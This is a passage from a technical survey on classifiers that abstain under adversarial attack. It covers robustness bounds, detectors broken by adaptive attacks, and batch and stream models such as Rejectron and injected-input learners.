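Al Makdah and colleagues write that the trade-off exists whichever region the predictor abstains on. However, their proof works only if some natural inputs fall in the added abstention region. If nobody naturally scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the bank can abstain anywhere in that range without raising its nominal error.

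The trade-off also differs from the loss of accuracy in adversarial training, which moves decision boundaries and can make a network mislabel more clean images. Here the predictor makes no additional mistakes on clean inputs but answers fewer of them. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues also derived a condition for the best abstention region. At every edge of the region, a small extension must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of nominal error. Otherwise the designer could do better by extending the region at one edge and shrinking it at another.

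### A plausibility test for published detectors

The search in Tramèr's construction is easy for loan scores, but for a neural network the program has to search a ball in thousands of dimensions for a point where a complicated function doesn't abstain. Tramèr considers this intractable, so the construction is not a practical way to build a robust classifier.

The construction is still useful for checking claims about robust detectors. It turns a finished detector into a classifier without further training data, so a detector with record-breaking robustness implies a classifier with record-breaking robustness, though one too slow to run. Tramèr argues that this slow classifier should surprise us almost as much as a fast one would, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust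 accuracy on the training images while doing much worse on new ones. This isn't a proof, and Tramèr says nobody knows whether slow computation could make classifiers much more robust.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed accuracy of 75% under L2 changes of up to 2.9, counting abstentions on altered images as successes. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy under changes of up to 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Another detector supposedly withstood L2 changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the evaluations had not used attacks designed to evade the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these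 defences.

The same comparison works with newer results. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Anyone who reports a higher figure for a detector at 16/255 is implicitly claiming that a classifier can exceed 73.71% at 8/255.

### Recovering answers lost to forced abstention

Tramèr's argument also applies to the forced abstention rate of a reliable predictor. Suppose no change within r alters the true label of any natural input. Then any answer a reliable predictor gives within r of a natural input x is the true label of x.

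Now let the predictor search within r/2 whenever it would abstain, and abstain only if the search finds nothing. Against an attacker limited to r/2, it still never errs. It also answers whenever the original predictor would have answered on the unaltered input, because that input is within reach of the search. Therefore

forced abstention rate at r/2, with the search ≤ clean abstention rate, without the search.

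In the earlier example where nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6, an attacker with r = 0.05 could make the plain version-space predictor abstain on 13.5% of applicants, although its clean abstention rate was about 1%. If the true cutoff is at least 0.1 from every natural score, searching within 0.05 of the received score lowers the forced rate to about 1%. For instance, if an attacker raises a score from 0.39 to 0.43, the search finds scores of up to about 0.396 that the predictor refuses, so it refuses this applicant too. Discarding thresholds close to the training data relies on the same assumption and lowered the forced rate to zero.

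The assumption about labels is essential. If scores are spread evenly and an attacker moves an applicant from 0.49 to 0.50, the search might find either a refusal below the abstention range or an approval above it.

### Passing abstentions to another classifier

In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) train more classifiers to recover the answers lost by abstaining. They begin with a learning algorithm whose classifiers make few errors on natural inputs but are robust on only a small share β of them, perhaps 10%. From each classifier h they build a selective classifier, which abstains on an input z unless h gives the same label to every natural input the attacker could have turned into z. If the attacker can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r, these are all the inputs within r of z.

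As with certificates, an attacker who alters a natural input x can force the selective classifier to abstain but can't make it give any label other than the one h gives x. If h gives the same label to every input within 2r of x, the attacker can't force an abstention either.

The full procedure is called β-RoBoost:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary examples and turn it into a selective classifier.
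2. Collect new examples on which an attacker can force every selective classifier built so far to abstain.
3. Train another classifier on those examples and make it selective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

At test time, the selective classifiers take turns in the order in which they were trained, and the first one that doesn't abstain supplies the answer. Each round protects at least a share β of the inputs that were still vulnerable. After T rounds, the attacker can force all the selective classifiers to abstain on at most a share (1 − β)^T of natural inputs. If each classifier errs on at most a share e of the natural inputs it was trained for, then

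share of inputs on which an attack can cause an error or an abstention ≤ e/β + (1 − β)^T.

If β = 10% and e is at most 0.5%, about 30 rounds bring this below 10%. The last term is then about 4%. The theorem allows for up to 1,200 times as many examples as a single round of training needs, because examples that defeat all the earlier classifiers become rare.

The classifiers have to be robust at 2r, although the final predictor only has to withstand changes of size r. Blum and colleagues showed that this requirement is not specific to their method. With two labels, any algorithm that learns to withstand almost all attacks at r can be converted into one whose classifiers are robust at 2r on nearly half of natural inputs.

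Robustness at r alone isn't enough when β is at most one half. In one counterexample, there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. The two inputs in a pair have different labels, and only one of them occurs naturally, but the attacker can turn either into the same altered input. A learner that labels each altered input by a coin flip makes no errors on natural inputs and withstands the attack on half of them on average. No learner can guarantee better, because the training data contain no information about pairs that don't appear in them. If β is above one half, robustness at r is enough for older boosting methods to work.

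The most demanding assumption is that the learning algorithm succeeds in every round. After a few rounds, the remaining examples are the ones every classifier so far has failed on, and the algorithm still has to find a classifier that is accurate on them and robust at 2r on a share β of them. If some photographs are hard for every available method, progress stops when only those remain. Blum and colleagues suggest trying the procedure with adversarially trained networks but leave it to others to test whether these meet the condition. Checking a network's predictions at every point within r of an input is also hard, so a practical version would need certificates and would abstain more often.

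*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser's thesis, presents the same equivalence between barely robust and strongly robust learning.

### An attacker that only an abstaining rule can resist

Abstaining has an advantage much larger than a factor of two in one model of attack, studied by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*. The last layer of a trained network represents each input by n numbers, called features, and a final rule chooses the label from them. A tiny change to the input can move the features a long way, so the model lets the attacker move them any distance, but only within a random flat subspace of k dimensions through their original position (a line when k = 1). The attacker knows the rule and the subspace before choosing where to move the features, and the true label never changes.

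They proved that every rule that always answers is vulnerable, however well separated the classes are. There is at least one class for which a random direction gives the attacker a chance of nearly one half or more of causing an error, on almost every input of that class. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw a ball in feature space so large that moving its centre to the features of almost any natural input hardly changes which points it contains.
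2. With two or more labels, some label covers at most half of the ball's volume. Take an input whose true label is this one.
3. Pick a random point in the ball centred on that input's features. The chance that the point has a different label is close to one half or more. The direction to the point is uniformly random, so an attacker who is given a random direction has at least this chance of reaching a wrong label.

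With ten labels, some label covers at most a tenth of the ball, so by the same argument the chance is about 90% or more. Bending the boundary around one class to protect it leaves less room for the others.

The random direction matters because a rule that always answers could sometimes classify correctly despite the attack if the attacker could change only one feature at a time. Suppose there are three features, with all inputs of one class at (1, 1, 1) and all inputs of the other at (−1, −1, −1). The lines along which the attacker can move one class never meet the lines for the other, so the rule can give each set of lines its own label.

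The abstaining rule that Balcan and colleagues propose is simple. It finds the training example whose features are nearest to those of the input. If the distance is less than a threshold τ, it gives that example's label, and otherwise it abstains. Let g be the distance from the original features to the nearest training example with a different label, and let m be the number of training examples. If the attacker can move along one random line, then

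probability that the attacker can cause an error ≤ m · (τ/g)^(n−1).

To cause an error, the attacker's line has to pass through a ball of radius τ around a training example from another class. Each such ball is at a distance of at least g from the original features. In many dimensions, only a tiny share of the directions from those features hit a given ball, and the factor m accounts for all the examples together.

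With 50,000 training examples, 128 features and a threshold τ of 0.5g, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. If τ is 0.9g, the bound rises to about 8%. With only 10 features, the bound guarantees nothing even when τ is 0.5g, because the balls could block every direction.

For a subspace with k dimensions, the bound is

m · ( cτ / (g · √(1 − k/n)) )^(n−k) + m · c₀^(n−k),

where c and c₀ are constants and c₀ is less than 1. The rule therefore remains safe against an attacker who controls many dimensions, as long as the feature space has many more and τ is small enough compared with g.

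A very large threshold makes the rule an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which always answers and is therefore vulnerable. A very small one makes it abstain on most natural inputs. Balcan and colleagues bound the clean abstention rate for inputs that form clusters. Suppose N balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a share q of natural inputs, and each ball contains at least a share β of them. Then

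m ≥ (1/β) · ln(N/p)

training examples are enough to bring the clean abstention rate down to q, with probability at least 1 − p. With this many examples, every ball probably contains one, and any two points in the same ball are at most τ apart. For 100 balls that each contain at least 0.5% of inputs, and p = 1%, about 1,850 examples are enough.

Balcan and colleagues also gave a method for choosing τ from data, and a second threshold for removing training examples that lie too close to another class. They tested the rule on features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and different ones apart. The rule had high robust accuracy and low abstention rates, and did much better than methods that always answer. These tests used the random-subspace attacker, so they don't show how well the rule would work if an attacker chose the pixel changes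 freely.

The forced abstention rate in this model is 100%, because the attacker can move along any line until the features are more than τ from every training example.

### Why the two results are compatible

Tramèr's theorem limits the advantage of abstaining to a factor of two, while in the random-subspace model only a rule that abstains can succeed. The results differ because the final rule has access to different information in each setting.

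Balcan and colleagues give an example in which all natural inputs have whole-number coordinates and the attacker can move an input by an L2 distance of at most 1/4. The network leaves natural inputs unchanged but turns even a tiny deviation into an enormous movement in a random direction. A classifier that uses only the resulting features and must always answer will fail on some class. But a classifier that uses the input itself can round every coordinate to the nearest whole number, which restores the original exactly.

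Tramèr's construction similarly searches the inputs close to the received one and finds the natural input, whose features are still in the right place. The impossibility theorem of Balcan and colleagues doesn't apply to this classifier because the classifier's answer depends on more than the features of the received input.

Tramèr's theorem also doesn't apply within feature space, because the attacker there has no maximum distance that could be halved. The abstaining rule isn't robust throughout a large ball, since an attacker who could choose the direction could cause an error by moving the features onto a training example of another class. The rule is safe only because a random line almost certainly misses all such examples.

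Abstaining can still be the better option for engineers with a finished network, because checking the distance to the nearest training example takes little compute. Nobody knows how to search the inputs around an image efficiently.

### When computing time is limited

Tramèr's proof requires that no wrong answer exists within r of the natural input. Some defences only make wrong answers hard to find. In the signature scheme of Garg and colleagues, for instance, altered inputs with valid signatures and wrong labels exist, but an attacker with limited time can't produce one. Tramèr's search has unlimited time, so it might find such an input and return the wrong label.

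In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting an attack with mitigating it (answering correctly despite the attack) when both the attacker and the defender have limited resources. For classification, they proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. For generative tasks, where a question can have many correct answers, they constructed a case in which, under several cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

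*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes a task where a defender can answer adversarial questions correctly but can't efficiently detect them. Each question contains the current state of a long computation, and a correct answer carries the computation further. Some questions are encrypted so that the defender can't tell how far the computation has gone. The attacker repeatedly turns the model's answers into new questions until one goes beyond the work done in training. The published model gets that question wrong, and no efficient test can distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question. But a defender who does more computation after receiving the question can continue from the encrypted state and answer correctly.

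For classification, Gluch and colleagues proved that if one side has roughly the square of the other side's resources, there is either a single natural-looking attack that fools all weaker defenders, a defence that withstands all weaker attackers, or both. The proof uses disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of an error, since they can't both be right. In a generative task, two different answers may both be correct, so disagreement isn't evidence of an attack.

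The defence has a weak guarantee. In one version of the result, it either keeps the expected error on the attacker's inputs to at most 25% or flags those inputs at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from its rate on natural ones. Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, so the defence can't rely on a natural input being nearby.

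## Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

A perturbation radius describes only attackers who keep their changes small. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point to spammers who get explicit images past detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture. Several models therefore let the attacker submit any input, as long as the true rule still determines its label.

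No program can answer every such input correctly, so it has to abstain on some of them, and each model has to specify which abstentions count against the program. If a spam filter holds back a spammer's own picture, nobody else loses anything. But when somebody tampers with other people's scans, those patients have to wait for a doctor if the program abstains. A model that doesn't penalize abstentions on attacked inputs therefore suits a spam filter much better than a hospital.

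### Rejecting after seeing the whole batch

An attacker who finds one input that a program labels wrongly can submit it a thousand times. The version-space predictor is safe from this, but for a class as simple as intervals on a line it may have to abstain on every new input. Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner look at the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it decides where to abstain:

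1. The learner receives m labelled natural inputs and picks a rule h that fits them all.
2. Nature draws m natural test inputs. The attacker, who knows the training data, h, the true rule and the learner's code, replaces as many of them as they like with any other inputs.
3. The learner sees the resulting batch and decides which inputs to reject. It gives the others the label that h gives them.

The guarantee covers two rates: the share of the attacked batch on which the learner errs, and the share of the m natural test inputs, as they were before the attack, that the learner's final decision would reject. Rejecting an input that the attacker made up doesn't count toward either rate.

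Their algorithm, called Rejectron, repeats three steps:

1. Among the rules that fit the training data, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
2. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the batch, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 1.

When Rejectron stops, every rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the batch, not counting rejected inputs. The true rule fits the training data, so h errs on at most that fraction.

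Rejectron rarely rejects natural inputs, for two reasons. It never rejects a training example, because c and h both fit the training data. Each round also rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so Rejectron stops after at most 1/ε rounds, and a small number of rules describes everything it rejects. A region with such a short description is unlikely to contain many natural inputs but none of the m training examples.

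Step 1 needs only an ordinary training program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a given data set. The learner gives it many copies of the training examples and one copy of each test input, with the test inputs labelled the opposite of h's answer. Finding such a rule is still computationally hard for many classes of rules.

### A forged batch

Suppose a bank knows that any forged applications have scores in a single band, but not where the band is. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and none of 1,000 past applications was forged, so h labels every application genuine. As in the earlier example of refused bands, the version-space predictor would abstain on every new score.

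Rejectron receives 1,000 new applications and uses ε = 5%. It looks for the gap between neighbouring past scores that contains the most new scores. In a natural batch, a gap rarely contains more than a dozen new scores, so Rejectron rejects nothing. If an attacker submits 200 copies of a forged application with a score of 0.803, they all fall into one gap, and Rejectron rejects them.

If the attacker submits only 50 copies, Rejectron accepts them all as genuine and errs on 5% of the batch. It can't err on more than 5%, because the true band contains no past score and so lies within one gap, and no gap still contains more than 50 accepted applications.

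The attacker might instead try to make Rejectron reject as many natural scores as possible. Each rejected gap uses up at least 51 of the 1,000 test inputs, so Rejectron can reject at most 19 gaps. Even the 19 longest gaps together cover only about 9% of natural scores on average.

If the past applications include some forgeries, the only uncertain cases fall in the gaps on either side of the known forgeries. A predictor that abstains in both gaps makes no errors.

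### How much data this takes

Let d now stand for the VC dimension of the class, which is 2 for intervals. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p,

natural rejection rate ≤ [ (2d/ε) · log₂(2m) + log₂(1/p) ] / m.

In the forgery example with p = 5%, this formula allows a rate of 88%, so it is far from exact for small samples. A larger ε permits more errors but fewer natural rejections. A suitable choice keeps both rates below

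√( 2d · log₂(2m) / m ) + log₂(1/p) / m.

For intervals, this is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 0.9% with a million. Without an attacker, an ordinary learner's error rate falls much faster, roughly like d/m.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid the square root for every class. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 99% of the files a company receives are copies of one harmless file, and 100 rare files make up 0.01% each. Exactly one rare file is malware. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 rare files have not yet appeared. Suppose the malware is one of them. The attacker draws every test input at random from the 100 rare files.

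If the learner calls the 37 unseen files harmless, it errs on 1% of the test inputs. If it rejects them all, it rejects 0.37% of natural files. Rejecting only some of them does no better on average, so the error rate and the rejection rate add up to at least 0.37%. Since d is 1, √(d/m) is 1% and d/m is 0.01%. More test inputs wouldn't help, because they have no labels.

The guarantee still holds if the attacker also adds correctly labelled examples to the training data, but it weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on 1% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate on natural inputs both stay below 3.5%. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the general trade-off. If the best rule has error λ, a learner that rejects at most a share q of natural inputs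 can't guarantee an error below the order of λ/q, however much data and computing time it has. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error bound has the same form.

### Why there is no limit on rejecting attacked inputs

Suppose the attacker fills the whole batch with scores from one gap in the bank's data. One rule that fits the data calls them all genuine and another calls them all forged. A learner that answers would be wrong on the entire batch under one of these rules, so it has to reject nearly everything. No guarantee of few errors can therefore come with a fixed limit on rejections in the attacked batch. What does hold is

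share of the attacked batch rejected ≤ natural rejection rate + share of inputs replaced.

The bound holds because every rejected input is either natural or supplied by the attacker. If the attacker replaces every input, the right-hand side is at least 100% and the bound is trivially true. Goldwasser and colleagues also state the bound for a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. In that version, the total variation distance between the two distributions takes the place of the share replaced. This distance is the smallest share of natural inputs that someone would have to change to produce the test distribution.

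An experiment tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker took one image that a classifier misread and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. A second classifier learned to tell training images from test images, and the algorithm rejected images that seemed to come only from the test batch. With a suitable rejection threshold, it made few errors and rejected few natural letters. A network trained to abstain without seeing the test batch handled unfamiliar capital letters well but failed on the copies.

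### A fixed price for every abstention

A hospital pays a doctor for every referral, whether or not somebody has altered the scan. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, therefore charge a fixed price α for each abstention in the attacked batch and 1 for each error ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data). The attacker can still replace any test inputs. Kalai and Kanade proved that, with probability at least 1 − p,

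average loss ≤ α × share of inputs replaced + [ 2d · log₂(2m) + log₂(1/p) ] / m.

For every way of abstaining on the batch, the algorithm computes the largest loss that any rule fitting the training data could produce. It then picks the way with the smallest such loss. This calculation requires only the training data and the test inputs, both of which the learner has.

To see why the bound holds, suppose a learner abstained on exactly the inputs the attacker replaced. Each abstention would add α to the loss, and the worst-case loss on the natural inputs would be the usual learning error. The actual learner can't identify the replaced inputs, but it chooses where to abstain by minimizing the worst-case loss over options that include this one, so its worst-case loss is no larger. The worst case covers every rule that fits the training data, including the true one, so the actual loss can't exceed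 it.

In the earlier hospital example, a referral counted as a twentieth of an error, so α is 0.05. If the class has d = 2, m is 10,000 and p is 5%, the learning term is 0.6%. If the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the loss is at most 2.1%, compared with 5% for sending every scan to a doctor. Even if the attacker replaces every input, the loss is at most 5.6%, which is not much worse than that 5%.

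The learning term falls like d/m, without the square root. An appendix to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* traces the difference to inputs that are rare in nature but common in the attacked batch, like the unseen files in the malware example. Under the earlier guarantee, rejecting these inputs uses up the allowance for rejecting natural inputs. Here only abstentions in the batch add to the loss, and almost all inputs in the batch are unnatural, so the term α × share replaced accounts for the added loss.

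Abstaining isn't always worthwhile when the training and test distributions differ. Suppose training scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and test scores evenly from 0 to 0.5. The total variation distance is one half, so the simple bound allows a loss of α/2 plus the learning term. But a rule's error rate can at most double from training to test, so if its training error is small enough, answering every input gives a lower loss. Kalai and Kanade give a sharper bound that accounts for this.

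The bound depends on how many inputs the attacker changes, not on how much each one is changed. A scan with one altered pixel counts as much as a scan replaced by random noise. Kalai and Kanade say that their algorithms "are not robust to such perturbations", though the algorithms may abstain on perturbed inputs instead of mislabeling them.

### A stream with injected inputs

Many programs have to respond to each input as it arrives. Goel and colleagues model this as a stream of T rounds. Before each round, an attacker chooses whether to inject an input of their own or let a natural one be drawn. The learner answers or abstains and is then given the correct label, but it is never told which inputs the attacker injected. Its total error is the number of wrong answers in all rounds plus the number of abstentions on natural inputs only.

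If the rules are thresholds, an attacker can cause a learner that must always answer to err in a constant fraction of the rounds by repeatedly injecting scores from the gap in which the cutoff must lie. The version-space predictor makes no errors and, over 10,000 rounds, abstains on fewer than 20 natural inputs on average. The injected scores help it because their labels narrow the gap.

For other classes it is better to risk a few errors. In the forgery example, the learner can label every application genuine until the first forgery, which it gets wrong. That forgery shows roughly where the band is, and from then on the learner abstains only in the gaps on either side. Over 10,000 rounds it makes one error and fewer than 40 natural abstentions on average, whereas the version-space predictor might abstain in almost every round.

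Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension d, provided that the learner knows the distribution of natural inputs (though not their labels). A class shatters a set of inputs if it can give them every combination of labels. Let ρₖ be the probability that the current version space shatters k fresh natural inputs. The algorithm begins with k = d:

1. For a new input, calculate what ρₖ would become if the label were 1, and if it were 0.
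2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρₖ, abstain. Otherwise, answer with the label that has the larger value.
3. Use the correct label to update the version space. When ρₖ is at most 1/Tᵏ, reduce k by 1.
4. When k reaches 0, behave like the version-space predictor.

Every error shrinks ρₖ by at least 40%, because the correct label was the one with the smaller value. Since ρₖ starts at no more than 1, it can shrink this way only about 2k · ln T times before it reaches 1/Tᵏ. Summing over the levels gives on the order of d² log T errors.

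The algorithm rarely abstains on natural inputs. If both values stay at 60% or more of ρₖ, they add up to at least 120% of it, so the version space can shatter many sets of k inputs whichever label the new input has. Each of these sets forms a shattered set of k + 1 when the new input is added, and the algorithm has already made shattered sets of that size very rare. The chance of abstaining on a natural input is therefore at most 5/T per round, and the expected total over all levels is at most 6d.

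For d = 2 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to at most 56 errors and an average of at most 12 abstentions on natural inputs, even if the attacker injects most of the inputs. With slightly different settings, the learner probably never abstains on a natural input, and makes only a few more errors. The guarantee also holds if the learner doesn't see the correct label after abstaining.

### Wrong labels in the stream

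With noisy labels, a single example no longer rules out a threshold. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) corrected some inaccuracies in the original proofs and extended the model to learning thresholds when labels are wrong with a fixed probability below one half.

The learner again knows the distribution of natural inputs. It abstains on the disagreement region and waits until it has enough labels from the middle third of that region, measured by natural probability. It then discards every threshold that makes many more mistakes on those labels than the best one does. The expected number of errors, compared with the true threshold, is at most 1, and the number of abstentions on natural inputs is of order log² T.

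The bound's constants are large. If 10% of labels are wrong, it allows abstentions on about 28,000 natural inputs in a million rounds, or 2.8%, and in more than half of the rounds when there are only 10,000. Heinzler's attacker also has less freedom, since they are not allowed to inject inputs from regions where natural inputs never occur.

### If the learner doesn't know the distribution

Without access to the natural distribution, a learner can't reliably estimate ρₖ from past inputs, because the attacker may have injected most of them. For classes of VC dimension 1, and for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, Goel and colleagues found algorithms that avoid this problem. Their total error is of order √(T log T), compared with log T when the distribution is known.

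Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that this gap exists. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected total error of order √T or more.

The proof uses a tree in which, for 10,000 rounds, every node has 100 children, down to a depth of at least 100. Each rule in the class gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, and 0 to all others. The attacker picks a path at random and divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and the next block uses the node one step down. The attacker picks one block at random to be the natural one and injects all the inputs in the others.

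All blocks look alike to the learner. Until the child on the path appears, answering 0 has a 1% chance of being wrong and abstaining has a 1% chance of being charged, because 1 block in 100 is natural. Either choice adds an average of 0.01 per round to the total of errors and charged abstentions. The child on the path takes about 63 rounds to appear on average, with the wait capped at the block's 100 rounds, so the expected total is about 0.63 per block and about 63 for the whole stream. The learner learns nothing about later blocks from an error in one. If it knew the distribution, it could recognise the natural block and abstain freely in all the others.

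Edelman and Goel also found an algorithm for straight-line boundaries in the plane, with a total error of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. If learners cannot abstain, attackers who add correctly labelled training examples can defeat every learner for this class.

Earlier algorithms for an unknown distribution covered only particular classes. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) reports that Yu and Blanchard found one for every class of finite VC dimension. Their guarantee applies to attackers who plan their injections in advance, without reacting to the learner. The paper also extends the √T lower bound from classes of VC dimension 1 to classes of VC dimension d.

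### When the learner doesn't know which changes are possible

Lechner and colleagues return to attackers who alter natural inputs, but the learner doesn't know how far or in what way the inputs can be altered. It knows only that the perturbation set belongs to a given family, such as balls of every radius, and that some rule in H makes no errors under the actual attack.

If the possible sets are nested, as balls around each input are, the learner doesn't need to abstain. It can choose the largest radius for which some rule correctly labels all the training examples and everything within that radius of them. With several kinds of perturbation, such as L2 and L-infinity balls, it can train one predictor for each kind and answer only where they all agree. Whatever the attacker does, at least one of these predictors is probably right, so a unanimous answer is probably right.

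Some problems require abstaining. Suppose all natural applicants score either 0.2 or 0.8, and a bank should refuse the low scorers and approve the high scorers. The attacker may be able to raise the low scores by up to 0.5 or lower the high scores by up to 0.5, but not both. The bank needs a cutoff above 0.7 in the first case and at most 0.3 in the second. The training data are the same in both cases, so no predictor that always answers can be guaranteed to withstand the attack. But a predictor that refuses at 0.2 and below, approves at 0.8 and above, and abstains in between makes no errors in either case.

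For some classes, the version-space predictor withstands every kind of perturbation, provided that the true rule does. Lechner and colleagues proved that a number of training examples of order

(d + ln(1/p)) · (θ/ε)²

is enough, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient the class can have, so the result covers thresholds but not intervals. The examples serve only to keep the clean abstention rate below ε, because abstaining on an altered input is free.

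### Who pays for an abstention

The models differ in what the attacker may do and in what counts against the learner:

| Model | What the attacker may do | Which errors it bounds | Which abstentions it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | replace any inputs in a test batch | all errors in the batch | only those on the natural inputs, as they were before the attack |
| Kalai and Kanade | replace any inputs in a test batch | all errors in the batch, counted together with the price of abstaining | all, at a fixed price α |
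| Goel and colleagues, Edelman and Goel | inject any inputs into a stream | all errors in the stream | only those on natural inputs |
| Heinzler | inject inputs into a stream with noisy labels, but only where natural inputs can occur | errors compared with the true threshold | only those on natural inputs |
| Lechner and colleagues | alter natural inputs within an unknown perturbation set | errors on natural and altered inputs | only those on unaltered inputs |

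None of these guarantees limits the forced abstention rate. In the bank example, where applicants all score 0.2 or 0.8 and the true cutoff is 0.5, an attacker with r = 0.01 can raise every 0.2 to 0.21 and lower every 0.8 to 0.79. Thresholds of 0.205 and 0.795 both fit the training data, so the data don't determine the label of either new score.

Rejectron rejects the whole batch. It makes no errors and would have accepted every original score, so it performs perfectly by its own measure. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm also abstains on everything if α is below one half. Its loss is then α per applicant, which is what their bound allows when the attacker has changed every input. Lechner and colleagues' predictor abstains on every altered score and has a loss of zero.

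In the stream model of Goel and colleagues, the learner sees the correct label after each round, so the attacker can't use 0.21 twice. But the attacker can inject 0.201, then 0.2011, then 0.20111, and the learner abstains each time without penalty, even though no score has moved by more than 0.01. Heinzler's model rules out this attack because nobody naturally scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If a few natural applicants did score there, the attack would be allowed, and abstentions on injected scores would still not be penalized.

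In all these cases except Heinzler's, the forced abstention rate is 100% at a radius of 0.01, although the clean rate is zero and no change alters a true label. If the attacker can alter only 2% of the applications, the batch models limit forced abstentions to at most 2% of the batch, but every applicant whose score the attacker altered gets one. To answer safely at 0.21, the bank would have to know that the true cutoff is more than 0.01 away from every natural score, and none of these models gives the learner such a distance.

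## Neural networks with a reject option under attack

The guarantees described so far require a search through a class of rules, which nobody can carry out for the networks that recognise photographs. Engineers therefore add an abstention rule to a network and measure how often it errs or abstains under attack. They can measure how often it abstains on unperturbed inputs without an attacker, but a better attack may raise any published rate of errors or forced abstentions.

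### Detectors and the attacker who knows about them

Many early designs were detectors, which look for signs of tampering and make the system abstain when they find any. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One was a digit classifier with an eleventh class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the eleventh class. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger in L2 norm than those needed to fool an undefended network.

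The other detectors did little better. Against attackers who knew the design, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much less effective than believed even against attackers who didn't know about them. The differences the designers had found between adversarial and natural images came from the particular attacks they had tried, and were not shared by all adversarial examples as they had hoped. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of detectors were hardly more resistant than their individual parts.

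Researchers now expect every defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is completely specified, by somebody who knows how it works and is bound only by the agreed limits, such as the perturbation radius. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. A good score against a standard set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a network with an unusual rule for abstaining is robust.

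A network that can abstain needs two kinds of test, one for attacks meant to cause a wrong label and one for attacks meant to cause an abstention. Earlier studies did not penalize abstentions on altered images, as Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, so those studies had no reason to run the second test.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

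The simplest design abstains when the network's highest class probability is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They set the threshold so that the network would abstain on about 5% of the clean images it labelled correctly. It abstained on 9.6% of all clean images, because it also rejected many that it would have mislabelled. Its accuracy rose from 82.1% on all clean images to 86.6% on those it did not reject.

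The threshold hardly helped under attack. Here, a network withstands an attack on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and gives no wrong label to any altered version the attack finds. At r = 8/255, the threshold raised the share of images on which the network withstood the attacks only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The gain was small because an attacker who knows about the threshold can often find an altered image that the network mislabels with high confidence.

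Another design, CCAT, trains the network to lose confidence as an attack moves an image away from the original. On MNIST it abstained on only 1.8% of clean digits and withstood attacks of up to 0.4 on 75.5% of them. But Chen and colleagues found that a change of at most 0.02 could make it abstain on 99.3% of the digits. Changes that small would rarely cause an ordinary network to make a mistake.

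CCAT also resisted errors less well under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it withstood the attack its designers used on 43.7% of images and a stronger attack on 27.7%. At 16/255, the figure fell from 38.2% to 8.8%.

### Abstaining near the decision boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, used distance from a decision boundary instead of confidence to decide when to abstain. Their baseline is an adversarially trained network that abstains on every input within a margin γ of a boundary. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large network, so the program runs an attack on each input and abstains if the attack finds a change of at most γ that alters the label.

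Count the distance to the boundary as positive if the network labels the input correctly and negative if it doesn't, and let F(t) be the share of natural inputs whose distance is below t. Then

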